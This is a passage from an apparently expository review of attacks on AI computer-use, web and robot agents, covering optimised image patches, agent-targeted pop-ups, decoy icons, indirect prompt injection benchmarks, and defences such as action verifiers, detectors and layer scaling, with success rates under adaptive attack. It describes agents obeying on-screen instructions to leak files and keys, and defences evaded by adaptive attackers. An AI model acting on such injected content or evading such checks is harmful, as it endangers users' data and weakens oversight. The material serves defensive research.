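The agent's software extracts only the label and the type of action from the model's output and discards the explanation around them. Han and colleagues traced which parts of the output reach the browser and optimised the attack for only those tokens. This shortened the target from 88 tokens to 9.5 on average and raised the success rate from 70.4% to 91.9%.

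By the same measure, the best of three earlier attacks, an adapted version of Chameleon, succeeded in 17.4% of cases. WebMirage reached 70.4% even when it optimised the full output, so most of its advantage must come from something else, probably the updated labels. The main figures come from page arrangements already used in the optimisation, but new arrangements lowered WebMirage's success rate by less than five percentage points in most categories.

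Once the agent had clicked the attacker's listing, it usually went on to complete the purchase, booking or other selection. On 13 public websites, where the researchers swapped the image only in their own browser, one agent selected the listing in 90.0% of cases and completed the process in 86.9%. The contrast with the 600 terminal cases makes sense, because a terminal attack needs several correct actions that the user's task doesn't call for, while clicking a listing is a single action that fits the task and the agent's normal behaviour completes the rest.

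WebMirage still depends on the attacker knowing the model. Its images worked in 81% to 94% of cases on models closely related to the one they were made for, but in only 4.5% to 23.8% on models from other families.

### Checking the action against the request

Aichberger and colleagues propose two defences, neither of which they tested. The first is a verifier that receives only the user's request and the agent's next action. All these attacks reach the model through the screenshot, so malicious pixels can't influence the verifier directly. In the second, the agent compares each action with the request and the current state of the task.

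Google has added a similar component to Chrome, a separate model called the user alignment critic. According to Google, the critic receives only metadata about a proposed action and can veto the action if it doesn't fit the user's goal. Google presents it as a defence against injected instructions, the readable kind of attack.

In the closest test of a verifier against image patches, Zhang and colleagues had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, compare each action with the user's instruction and stop the agent if the action seemed inconsistent or risky. On a simulated music site, the Chameleon attack's success rate fell only from 43.75% to 36.42%, even though the attack sent the agent to a website the user had not asked for. The verifier also blocked some legitimate actions and delayed every step. A better model might do better, but a verifier that can't see the screen has little basis for judging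 whether an unexpected step is a reasonable part of the task.

Checks for risky actions help even less when the attacker wants the agent to do something ordinary, such as click on a product, which is not dangerous in itself. Han and colleagues tested WebGuard, which rates the risk of an action before the browser executes it, and WebMirage's success rate stayed at 91.9%. Such checks should be more useful against the terminal attacks, because copying a private key when the user asked for a Python version number is much easier to recognise as wrong.

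Some checkers do look at the screen. DeAction (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026, *When Actions Go Off-Task*) quickly approves actions that clearly serve the user's request. For the others, it checks the screenshot for malicious instructions and predicts what the action would do. If it rejects an action, it sends the agent an explanation and requests another. In a test of attacks that used readable instructions, DeAction cut the attack success rate by over 90%. On a separate set of 2,264 human-labelled actions, its best version caught 76.8% of those that departed from the user's intent, and 89.9% of its alarms were correct.

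These results may not carry over to optimised patches. A patch contains no instructions for DeAction to detect, so it would have to rely on its judgement of the action. An adaptive attacker could also try to fool the checker with the same patch. The patch that worked on three Llama models shows that one image can control several related models when their weights are public. A checker built on a different model with secret weights would probably be much harder to fool, since patches have transferred poorly between model families.

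Liu, Sun and colleagues recommend limits that don't depend on a model's judgement, such as requiring confirmation before an agent changes system settings, or running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment without access to important files. They tested none of these limits. A ban on terminals would have stopped their attacks, but it would also have prevented the agents from doing any of the four user tasks. A narrower rule that denies access to private keys would still allow those tasks, but it would protect only against attacks that target the keys.

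## Pop-ups and other on-screen distractions

Optimised patches usually require access to the model's weights and rarely work on other model families. A pop-up avoids both obstacles because any model that can read a screen can read the pop-up's text. The attacker only needs a place to show it, such as an advertising slot or a picture in an email. Pop-ups also appear when there is no attacker, so they are a useful test of whether an agent can keep to its task.

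### Pop-ups written for agents

Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) built pop-ups from four parts in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*. A headline restated the user's task in a few words, an instruction told the agent exactly where to click, and a banner reading "OK" made the pop-up look like a button. The fourth part, which only some agents receive, was a text description of the image.

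The study tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 50 easy desktop tasks from OSWorld and 72 easy web tasks from VisualWebArena, two standard test environments. A pop-up appeared in an empty part of the screen at every step where there was room, and clicking it had no effect.

On average, the agents clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps in which one appeared. Average task success fell from about 35% to 18%, a relative drop of 47%. Most of the loss was on the desktop, where success fell from about 25% to 5%, compared with 53% to 46% on the web. Many of the web tasks needed only a few correct steps, so an agent could waste several clicks and still finish. A single click on a real pop-up might have opened a malicious site or started a download.

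A low click rate per step can still be dangerous because one click can be enough. In a later test that included a warning, an agent clicked in only 10.4% of steps but at least once in 44% of tasks.

### What newer agents do

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents on 50 desktop tasks with pop-ups that a language model wrote to fit each task. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked the option that meant trusting the pop-up in at least one of three runs. The success rate was 92% to 100% on six open models, 94% on Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 44% on Claude 4.5 Opus.

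These figures are inflated because they count a task if the agent clicked in any of three runs. Opus's rate in a single run could have been from about 15% to 44%. Sonnet clicked in all three runs on at least 60% of the tasks, so occasional slips do not explain its result. The two may have differed because, in the transcripts, Opus considered where a pop-up had come from and concluded that it was not a real browser message, while Sonnet treated such pop-ups as genuine.

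*GhostEI-Bench* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on simulated Android phones. In 75 of its 110 cases, a deceptive window or text message appeared while the agent was working, for example when it opened a certain app. The other cases involved harmful requests from the user or sensitive information already on the phone. The researchers excluded cases that an agent failed through its own incompetence. Across all three kinds of case, attacks fully or partly succeeded in 16% of the remaining cases for GPT-5 and between 40% and 56% for the other models in the main comparison. GPT-5 also completed the most tasks, so it did not avoid attacks simply by doing less. The deceptive windows and messages were the most effective kind of attack.

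### Distractions without an attacker

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Caution for the Environment*, asked whether agents lose track of their task when nobody is trying to mislead them. They made 1,198 screenshots with four kinds of distraction:

- a pop-up box on a shop's homepage (662 screenshots)
- a fake entry among search results (250)
- an invented product among recommendations (176)
- chat messages that suggest a different action (110)

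Ten models each had to name the next action. An action was faithful if it served the user's goal, for example by closing the pop-up or choosing a real search result. It was distracted if it followed the inserted content, and invalid if it matched no action available on that screen.

If invalid actions weren't counted separately, an incompetent agent could appear to resist distractions. SeeClick, a model trained to operate interfaces, followed the fewest distractions (6.8%), but 47% of its actions were invalid. GPT-4o followed 9.1% of them and acted faithfully in 74% of cases.

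Ma and colleagues then made perception easier by giving the models a written list of the available actions. On the pop-up screenshots, GPT-4o's rate of distracted actions rose from 6.5% to 26.0%, and its rate of faithful actions fell from 86.6% to 73.0%. The researchers conclude that easier perception does not solve the problem and sometimes makes it worse.

That is true of GPT-4o, but some of the other increases are misleading. Qwen-VL-chat's distracted actions on pop-ups rose from 16% to 76%, mainly because its invalid actions fell from 84% to 5%. The distracted share of its valid actions fell from 98% to 80%. By this measure, the list made five of the ten models more distractible on pop-ups, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the other five less so. On the search pages, the list cut GLM-4v's distracted actions from 36% to 3%. Better perception can therefore help, although a model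 can still choose the wrong option when it sees them all.

Tests on single screenshots can't measure whether an agent would recover from a mistake, so Sun and colleagues also added their everyday disturbances to complete desktop tasks. Pop-ups cut the success rate of UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the best of the nine existing models they tested, from 24.2% to 10.3%. The agent sometimes clicked a pop-up even when the button it needed was fully visible. General-purpose models also did worse with pop-ups, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed only about 5% and 4% of the tasks on clean screens, so their success rates could fall by only a few percentage points.

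### Ordinary icons as decoys

A distraction doesn't need text. In *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) added ordinary icons from real apps and websites to 885 screenshots to make agents click in the wrong place.

A VLM received the screenshot, the agent's current instruction and the location of the correct button, then proposed which icons to add and where. Software found matching icons in a large collection and pasted them in, rejecting any that covered too much of the button or looked too much like it. The search ran for up to five rounds. Each round tried three sets of up to three icons and kept the most promising set for the next. The search needed access to an agent's clicks but not to its weights.

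The researchers distinguished clicks that missed the correct button from clicks that landed on an added icon. With decoys on screen, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most robust model in the main comparison, missed its target in 22.2% of cases and clicked a decoy in 15.3%. Random icons in random places made it miss in about 3.2%. Decoys made two open models, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and GUI-Owl-7B, miss in 33% and 52% of cases, respectively, while random icons made them miss in about 8% and 23%.

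These rates count a screenshot as a success if any of up to 15 altered versions worked. After the first round of three versions, the success rate against Claude was only 7%. Decoys were also unreliable. Once an attack on UI-TARS had succeeded, the agent clicked an added icon in 23% of the remaining attempts.

Yang and colleagues describe transfer between models as near-perfect because icons developed against either of two open models worked about equally well on any given third model. This shows that the choice of development model hardly matters, but models may still differ in how vulnerable they are.

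The attack also assumes more control than most attackers have. Someone who buys an advertisement can't put icons in another program's toolbar and usually doesn't know which button the agent is about to click.

### What draws the click

An agent might click a pop-up because it stands out, seems relevant to the task, or contains an instruction, or because the agent treats clearing the screen as necessary before continuing. Zhang and colleagues changed one part of their pop-up at a time, which helps separate these explanations. The table shows the share of steps in which the agent clicked the pop-up. The desktop tests used GPT-4 Turbo, and the web tests used GPT-4o.

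| Pop-up | Desktop, screenshot only | Desktop, screenshot and text | Web, screenshot and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.3% | 91.8% | 62.1% |
| Half the size | 87.4% | 90.1% | 60.0% |
| No text at all | 2.4% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Headline guesses the user's task | 53.9% | 34.4% | 8.0% |
| Headline warns of a virus | 90.0% | 58.3% | 1.1% |
| Says to click "here", without a location | 11.3% | 72.8% | 58.4% |

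The visual prominence of pop-ups alone explains little of their effect on agents. Halving the pop-up's size hardly mattered, and agents almost never clicked a blank one. Sun and colleagues also tested marks and subtitles drawn over the screen, which lowered UI-TARS-1.5-7B's success by less than two percentage points. In *LaSM* (Yan, Gui and colleagues, 2025), red text and larger pop-ups had no consistent effect across two models.

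Relevance to the task matters more, but how much depends on the setting. On the web, the attack almost disappeared when the headline no longer restated the user's request. This limits the attack in practice, because an advertiser usually doesn't know what the user has asked for. On the desktop, attacks based on a guess at the task from the screen's contents still worked in a third to a half of steps.

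Relevant content can also mislead an agent without containing any instruction, as with the decoy icons. UI-TARS missed its target in 33% of cases under the full attack, 27% when Yang and colleagues kept their descriptions of suitable icons but placed the icons at random, and 8% with random icons. The icons' appearance therefore seems to have mattered more than their position. But the random icons came from a simpler procedure that did not learn from earlier attempts, which probably explains part of their lower miss rate.

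Instructions in a pop-up can lower agents' task success even when the agents rarely click the pop-up itself. Zhang and colleagues used another version of their pop-up to tell web agents to click a randomly chosen element. The agents rarely clicked the pop-up, but their task success fell to 34.7%, compared with 45.8% under the original attack and 63.9% without an attack. They had apparently followed the instruction and clicked other parts of the page, where clicks had an effect, unlike clicks on the pop-up.

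The low rate for "here" with screenshots alone is probably because GPT-4 Turbo was poor at working out coordinates from a picture, not because it resisted the attack. The original pop-up supplied the coordinates. An agent that locates buttons well might follow the vaguer instruction too.

The agents didn't need to click these pop-ups to clear the screen, because the pop-ups were in empty space. But they may have treated them as obstacles, since the screenshot-only agent tended to deal with the virus warning before returning to the user's task. Ma and colleagues studied boxes that the agent did have to dismiss, where the danger was choosing the wrong button. In a small test with eight user goals, they reworded the accept button so that it also seemed to fit the user's goal. GPT-4o's distracted actions rose from 5% to 39%, even though the rest of the box made clear what the button did.

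The decoy icons change which element the agent identifies as its target, much as altered surroundings change how a detector labels an object. With the pop-ups, by contrast, the agent usually reads the text correctly but treats the attacker's text as part of its task.

### Agents that also read a description of the screen

Some agents receive an accessibility tree, a structured text description of the interface that screen readers also use. Zhang and colleagues tested agents that received both this tree and a screenshot with numbered labels on its elements. The added information raised average success on desktop tasks without pop-ups from about 15% to 36%, but the agents still clicked the original pop-ups in 92% of steps, compared with 93% for agents with screenshots alone.

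An attacker can also influence the agent through an image's text description, because whoever supplies an image usually writes its description too. When the researchers left the description empty, the click rate fell from 91.8% to 68.1% on the desktop and from 62.1% to 42.9% on the web. The agents' written reasoning also changed with their input. In successful desktop attacks, agents given the accessibility tree mentioned the restated task in 62% of the samples and the "OK" banner in 6%, while agents given only screenshots mentioned the task in 2% and the banner in 52%.

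Text from the accessibility tree did help against the virus warning, which fooled the agent with the tree in 58% of steps and the screenshot-only agent in 90%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that safety training on text made the warning easier to recognise. By contrast, replacing "OK" with "ADVERTISEMENT" helped the screenshot-only agent more. The rate at which it was fooled fell from 93.3% to 66.5%, while the rate for the agent with the tree fell from 91.8% to 77.9%.

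### Warnings and training

The simplest defence is to tell the agent to ignore pop-ups. When Zhang and colleagues added this to the system prompt, no click rate changed by more than three percentage points. Also telling agents to ignore all on-screen instructions to click lowered the rate to 52% for the screenshot-only desktop agent and 72% for the one with the tree, but hardly changed it on the web. Such a rule might also make agents ignore legitimate instructions. Repeating the warning at every step worked better, although slightly rewording the pop-up brought back some of the clicks.

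The researchers think the agents could not tell pop-ups from the rest of the screen. They also found cases in which an agent's written reasoning was correct and did not mention the pop-up, but the agent clicked as the pop-up instructed. A monitor that checks only the reasoning would miss these cases.

In the phone tests by Chen and colleagues, asking an agent to reflect on its actions lowered the vulnerability rate from 55% to 49% for GPT-4o and from 42% to 35% for a chat version of GPT-5. Explicit reasoning did not lower the rate, which stayed at 40% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and rose from 55% to 60% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

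Training has produced larger gains in ordinary conditions. Sun and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B by trial and error on desktops with disturbances. They also had the trained model act as an "onlooker" that describes changes on the screen and checks for faults such as a lost connection. The success rate rose from 10.3% to 21.5% with pop-ups and from 24.2% to 27.8% on clean screens. The 128 training tasks came from the same benchmark, so the improvement may be smaller on unfamiliar disturbances.

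### Scaling a model's middle layers

LaSM, the defence that Yan and colleagues proposed, changes the model without retraining it. Each transformer layer contains an attention step and a small network, called an MLP, that processes every token separately. LaSM multiplies the weights of both by a number α slightly above 1, but only in some layers.

Yan and colleagues first compared the attention maps of Qwen2-VL-7B when it closed a pop-up and when it did something else. The maps differed most in layers 21 to 26 of 28, but scaling those layers made the model worse at closing pop-ups. The researchers then started with all layers scaled and narrowed the range from both ends, keeping the layers whose scaling improved the results. They settled on layers 7 to 18, with α = 1.1.

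The queries and keys each grow by about 10%, so their matching scores grow by about 21%, which concentrates attention on the highest-scoring tokens. Gu and colleagues instead divided the scores to spread attention more evenly and protect image classifiers from patches.

On pop-up screenshots from Ma and colleagues, LaSM raised the share of pop-ups the model closed from 8% to 85%. The 85% was the best result from the search for layers, so it is probably optimistic. On a separate set of 2,400 screenshots with 12 pop-up designs, the share rose from about 17% to 67%.

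Yan and colleagues conclude that misdirected attention is a core weakness of these agents. Their ablation makes this doubtful, because scaling only the attention weights reduced the success rate to 0.95%, and scaling only the MLPs reduced it to 0.47%. The method is also sensitive to α. In one series of tests, its success rate was 29% at α = 1.05, 95% at 1.10 and 16% at 1.30.

The single-screenshot tests may also reward agents that close things out of habit. Every screenshot contained a pop-up, and only closing it counted as a success, so an agent that always clicked the cross would have scored 100%. The prompt in the main comparison gave the cross as its first example of an answer, and when α was set too high, the model repeated that answer over and over. The example in the prompt can't explain all of the gain, because OS-Atlas-Pro-7B, which had to give coordinates instead, improved from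 13% to 85%.

Telling the unmodified Qwen model in its prompt to close the page if nothing on it was useful worked better than LaSM on the same test. With that instruction, the model closed 93% to 96% of the pop-ups. The researchers report that the prompt was much less reliable on screens that also contained useful buttons.

The most realistic test used 224 phone tasks that OS-Atlas completed without error when there was no pop-up. A pop-up at the top of the screen in one step reduced task success to 18.8%, and LaSM raised it only to 30.4%. With LaSM, the agent closed 41.9% of the pop-ups, so more than a quarter of the tasks where it did so still failed at another step. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that LaSM seems to cause problems elsewhere in a task. They also found that the model almost always ignored a pop-up that appeared while it was typing and kept entering text.

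## Web-agent defences tested against attackers who know them

Warnings in the prompt stopped some agents from clicking pop-ups, but slightly rewording the pop-ups brought back some of the clicks. A defence may therefore look strong only because nobody has tried to get around it. Three benchmarks make the tests harder. VPI-Bench follows each attack beyond the first click, RedTeamCUA restricts the attacker to places where ordinary users can write, and AdaptiveVPI lets the attacker revise a page using feedback from the defence.

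### Attempts and completed harm

Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *VPI-Bench*, built 306 test cases on replicas of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email client. In each case, the user asked for something harmless, such as the cheapest pair of glasses, while the screen displayed instructions to do something else, such as send a private file to a stranger. The 2024 study of pop-up attacks measured only clicks, whereas VPI-Bench gave agents access to files, a terminal or a cloud storage account. Three language models then voted on whether the agent had attempted the attacker's task and whether it had completed it.

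Claude 3.7 Sonnet, running as a computer-use agent, attempted the attacker's task in 59% of the Booking.com cases and completed it in 37%. Running as a browser-use agent, which works only inside a browser and can also read the page's elements, the same model attempted the task in every case and completed it in 98%. Cao and colleagues attribute the computer-use agent's lower rates to Anthropic's training against injection and an extra layer of protection in its computer-use software. The training can't explain the gap, because both agents used the same model. The extra layer might, but so might the malicious tasks, which differed between the two kinds of agent.

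Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 97% of cases when the user asked it to reply to emails, compared with 17% when the user asked for a summary. Replying already involves writing and sending messages, so the attacker's instruction fitted the user's request. As with the pop-ups, context affected what the agent treated as part of its task.

In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads during its task. They connected a virtual desktop to copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site. The attacker could only write where those sites accept text from users, such as in a comment or a message, and couldn't draw a pop-up or change the layout. The benchmark has 864 cases, made by pairing 9 user goals with 24 attacker goals and wording each pair in 4 ways. Scripts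 checked the computer for damage, such as a deleted file, and a language model judged whether the agent had attempted the attacker's goal.

| Agent | Attempted | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 64.4% | 42.9% |
| Operator, user approves everything | 47.8% | 30.9% |
| Operator, user stops flagged actions | 14.1% | 7.6% |

An attack counted as completed if it worked in any of three runs. The gap between the attempted and completed columns is mostly due to the agents' lack of skill. GPT-4o tried to leak files through the forum in 88% of cases but never succeeded. Liao and colleagues started these runs on the page containing the attack so that poor navigation would not be mistaken for resistance.

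They then reran the 50 most successful attacks with agents starting from the beginning of the task. Attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 50% of the time, and in 15 cases it never found the injected page. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to find the page only twice, and 83% of the attacks on it succeeded. A more capable agent can therefore be more dangerous when deceived. But Opus 4.6, which was even more capable, recognised the injection in 25 of the 50 cases and fell for the other 25. These rates describe only the hardest cases. With Operator's checks on, attacks succeeded 7.6% of the time across the whole benchmark and 46% of the time on these 50 cases when it started at the injected page.

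### Requests that look ordinary

Both benchmarks use instructions whose harmful purpose is visible on the screen. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents AdaptiveVPI, a benchmark whose attacks don't show their purpose on the screen. It places a pop-up over pictures of ten real websites, including Walmart, Airbnb and the BBC. The pop-up looks like a human-verification check, a sign-in prompt or a permission request. Its button leads to a file download, a sign-in form or a permission page that the attacker controls, but the address appears only in the page's code, not in the screenshot.

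Combining six pop-ups, three destinations and ten sites gave 180 pages for each kind of agent. The computer-use agent saw only screenshots and clicked at coordinates. The browser-use agent also received a numbered list of the page's interactive elements. Both ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters.

Zhang and colleagues recorded three outcomes. Let α be the first step at which the defence raises an alarm or blocks an action, with α = ∞ if it never does.

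- Diversion: the agent has reached the attacker's page by step α.
- Engagement: the agent interacts with that page, for example by clicking or typing, before step α.
- Compromise: before step α, the agent requests the file, types something into the sign-in form or grants the permission.

A download needs only one click and has no landing page, so it counts only towards compromise, and compromise can exceed engagement. In one test of a detector called SnapGuard, diversion was 77%, engagement was zero and compromise was 24%. SnapGuard stopped every attack that needed a second step on the attacker's page, but about 73% of the downloads went through.

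Counting only completed attacks can also hide harm. When Zhang and colleagues ran VPI-Bench's pop-ups on their browser-use agent, the agent attempted the attacker's task in 98.8% of runs and completed it in 35.1%. Many of the incomplete attacks asked the agent to upload a file and then delete or edit it. The agent nearly always submitted the upload form and then failed to delete or edit the file. These attacks counted as failures, although the agent had apparently already uploaded the file.

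### Three kinds of defence

Content detectors check content for attacks before the agent reads it. WARD is a small VLM trained to classify pages as malicious or harmless, and Zhang and colleagues tested it in two sizes. SnapGuard combines statistics of the screenshot with phrases found in it. Three simpler detectors served as baselines.

DeAction, the action guard tested here, checks each action against the user's request before the agent takes it.

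Four of the defences change the prompt and leave the decision to the agent. Three are warnings from earlier studies, and the fourth, In-Context Defense (ICD), gives the agent a few worked examples of cautious reasoning.

The fixed attack used the same pages against every defence. The adaptive attacker knew how each defence worked but not its weights, and had a language model revise each page for up to ten rounds using feedback from the defended agent. The table shows compromise rates.

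| Defence | Computer-use, fixed | Computer-use, adaptive | Browser-use, fixed | Browser-use, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | – | 89.3% | – |
| WARD, 0.8 billion parameters | 92.0% | 96.3% | 88.7% | 95.4% |
| WARD, 2 billion parameters | 91.5% | 96.1% | 87.0% | 92.0% |
| SnapGuard | 24.3% | 78.3% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| Image classifier | 92.0% | 96.9% | 89.3% | 95.6% |
| General VLM as detector | 92.0% | 95.9% | 89.3% | 95.9% |
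| Text classifier | – | – | 89.3% | 94.3% |
| DeAction | 60.9% | 88.3% | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| VPI-Bench warning | 96.5% | 99.1% | 89.4% | 96.7% |
| Pop-up warning | 98.7% | 99.3% | 91.9% | 94.8% |
| General injection warning | 97.2% | 98.7% | 93.7% | 97.4% |
| ICD | 36.9% | 69.8% | 90.9% | 95.2% |
| Mean of the defences | 78.2% | 91.9% | 81.4% | 92.0% |

### What adaptation added

Most of these defences had already failed against the fixed pages. The three baseline detectors raised no alarms, and with the warnings, compromise stayed about the same or rose. The larger version of WARD cut the computer-use agent's compromise rate on VPI-Bench's download pop-ups from 82.7% to zero, but hardly reduced it on AdaptiveVPI's fixed pages. The two sets of pages differ in several ways, but the obvious explanation is that AdaptiveVPI's pages hide the purpose of the request, which required no knowledge of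 WARD.

Adapting the attacks weakened the few defences that had seemed to work. The attack success rate against SnapGuard rose by more than 50 percentage points on both agents. Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms on the fixed pages had come from a check of the screenshot's visual complexity, so it had been responding more to how the test pages looked than to the attack.

DeAction and ICD still gave some protection against the adaptive attack where they addressed the danger directly. DeAction limited the compromise rate to 43.3% on the browser-use agent's permission pages. ICD limited it to 46.7% on the computer-use agent's sign-in pages, probably because its examples show an agent refusing to enter credentials.

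On ordinary pages, some with a cookie banner, DeAction raised false alarms in 43 of 60 runs with the browser-use agent and 5 of 60 with the computer-use agent. Zhang and colleagues had replaced DeAction's original model with the same 8-billion-parameter model that ran the agents, so a better model might raise fewer false alarms. They also ended a run at the first blocked action, whereas DeAction normally explains the problem and lets the agent try again.

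Retraining a detector on the attacks had a similar drawback. A version of WARD trained on the benchmark's pages reduced compromise to zero, but it also flagged 39% of harmless pop-ups for the computer-use agent and 77% for the browser-use agent. The zero appears to be for the fixed pages, so it doesn't show how the retrained detector would do against attacks newly adapted to it.

Some of the increase under adaptation comes from something other than evading a defence. The image classifier raised no alarms even before adaptation, yet the compromise rate for the computer-use agent rose from 92.0% to 96.9%, apparently because the revised pages were more convincing to the agent. An adaptive test without any defence would show how much of each increase comes from this effect.

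### How far the 92% carries

A warning or a few examples can do little for an agent that falls for nine in ten fixed pages, and they might help stronger models more. Zhang and colleagues tried the successful pages on two other models, Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B, and the compromise rate stayed above 80% with every defence. Image patches usually transfer far less well. However, the researchers selected pages that had worked in at least two of three runs on Qwen, and neither of the other models is close in size to the leading commercial ones.

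The mock pages probably matter more. The pop-up had only one button and covered a picture of a homepage, so an agent looking for the cheapest television could do little except press it. On a working site, it could use the search box or close the pop-up, so these rates may partly reflect a lack of alternatives. The sign-in measure also favours the attacker, because any typed text counted, whether or not it was a real password.

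The attacker in this test had more information than a real one might, because it knew the user's task and received the defence's explanations, which a company could keep private. But anyone can run a public product on their own account and watch how it responds, and a patient attacker wouldn't stop after ten rounds of feedback. Zhang and colleagues measured the rates by running each selected page three more times, so the rates don't count lucky rounds of the search.

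### What developers report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, gives much lower figures. Anthropic released a successor in November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The table shows the share of attack attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios with at least one success. All the models used extended thinking.

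| Model | Computer use, no probes | Computer use, probes | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |
| Opus 5 | 0.18% (1 of 14) | 0.18% (1 of 14) | 2.09% (7 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |
| Sonnet 5 | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 1.46% (4 of 14) | 0.28% (2 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |
| Fable 5 | 2.50% (6 of 14) | 1.93% (5 of 14) | 6.04% (18 of 110) | 0.09% (1 of 110) |

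The probes inspect incoming content for injected instructions before the model acts on it. Auto mode adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Safeguards had also lowered the attack success rate a year earlier, when Anthropic reported that browser attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 8.0% of attempts on the model alone, 7.6% with its old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

It would be wrong to subtract 0.07% from 92% and call the difference progress. The first number is a share of attempts, and the attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario. If each attempt had an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

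1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 0.07% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is about 13%, close to the 2 scenarios in 14 that Anthropic observed. But attempts generally aren't independent, because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without safeguards as 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% within 200. With safeguards, the figure for 200 attempts was still 57.1%. If attempts had been independent, a 17.8% success rate would have made success practically certain long before the 200th. Liao and colleagues' 50% for the same model lies between Anthropic's two figures without safeguards, and all these results are compatible.

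The attackers also differed. Anthropic's browser test applied attacks developed against the older Opus 4.7 to the newer models, while AdaptiveVPI's attacker revised its pages against the system it was attacking. Attacker strength can greatly change the success rate. On the same 40 scenarios in Anthropic's coding tests, a more thoroughly trained attacker raised success against Fable 5.1 from 9.3% to 56.9% of attempts without probes, and from 2.1% to 12.8% with them.

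The results for "Fable 5.1" also include answers from an older Claude model, which takes over when a filter for dangerous cyber or biology content blocks a request. In the browser test without safeguards, 21 of the 29 successful attacks happened when the older model was answering. Those attacks show that the product as a whole was vulnerable, but they provide little evidence about the new model.

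The nearest equivalents for OpenAI and Google come from outside tests. Liao and colleagues' figures for OpenAI's Operator are from 2025. Gray Swan, a security company, ran a benchmark of 37 scenarios covering graphical interfaces, coding and other tools. In Anthropic's published results, the most resistant model from another developer was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, against which attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 9.2% of cases. The rate for Fable 5.1 was 1.0% overall, but 4.1% on graphical interfaces. The Claude models ran without safeguards specific to injection, while Anthropic believes the others ran on public services that may have had some.

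Even figures from this one benchmark aren't always comparable. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 within 15 attempts. In September, after adding nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks, Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model. The Decoder also noted OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved. If so, it matters what an agent can still do after an attack deceives it.

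### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Operator paused to ask the user for permission before critical actions, and also paused when a separate check suspected an injection. When the user approved everything, 30.9% of attacks succeeded, compared with 7.6% when the user stopped whatever Operator flagged. The second figure assumes a user who is always present and never clicks "approve" out of habit. In the 50 cases run from the beginning, the injection check stopped 30 attacks and the request for permission only 3. Most of the benefit in those cases came from detection, which an adaptive attacker could try to evade. However, the check may have acted before Operator reached any action that needed permission.

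Cao and colleagues suggest that the operating system should distinguish an agent's actions from a person's and apply stricter rules to the agent, such as extra verification before it deletes a file. They did not test this or measure how often it would interrupt legitimate work. Anthropic's auto mode doesn't depend on a user's attention in the same way, and it reduced the success rate of browser attacks on Fable 5.1 from 2.64% to zero. That test contained only attacks, so it didn't measure how often auto mode blocks legitimate actions.

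Another defence separates planning from perception. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan listing the permitted kinds of action. A second model reads the screen and reports what it finds, but can't add steps. A plan for finding the cheapest television would allow searching and comparing prices but not downloading, so a misleading button couldn't start a download, however ordinary it looked. Google's critic for Chrome, which receives only metadata about a proposed action, applies part of this idea.

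The separation works only if software can determine what an action will do. Screen coordinates don't show where a click leads, but the browser has the link's address and could check it against the plan. This would address the weakness that AdaptiveVPI exploits. But legitimate websites also require sign-ins and checks that the user is human, sometimes on another company's domain, and a plan made without seeing the page can't cover them all. When the agent met a step missing from the plan, it would have to stop or ask the user.

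Neither AdaptiveVPI nor RedTeamCUA tested such a design, so they don't show how many tasks it would break. Liao and colleagues found that attacks succeeded less often when users gave more specific instructions and when the task left the agent less freedom. To get that safety, users would have to do more of the planning themselves. A plan also can't prevent harm from actions it allows, such as choosing the product whose seller has altered the photo.

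## Printed patches against robot control models

An attacker can interfere with a robot that runs on a vision-language-action model (VLA) by placing a printed patch in view of its camera. The patch has to keep working while the robot moves.

If a patch shifts the gripper 1 mm to the left at every step, the gripper is 10 cm off course after 100 steps. But the robot's camera images also show where the gripper has moved, and the robot may correct the error, so the patch has to keep causing the error in every new frame. A camera on the robot's wrist sees the patch from a new angle and distance at each step, and the arm can hide the patch by passing in front of it.

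### Turning a wrong label into a wrong movement

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) published the first patch study on VLAs, *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. They attacked OpenVLA, an open model that outputs seven numbers for each step: three for the change in position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. It picks each number from 256 bins, much as a classifier picks a label. Neighbouring bins are only about 0.007 apart, so making the model pick bin 101 instead of bin 100 would count as a misclassification but barely change the arm's movement.

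Their main attack, UADA, therefore targets the size of the error. Let p_b be the probability that the model gives to bin b. With white-box access, the attacker minimises

(Σ_b p_b · b/256 − y_far)²

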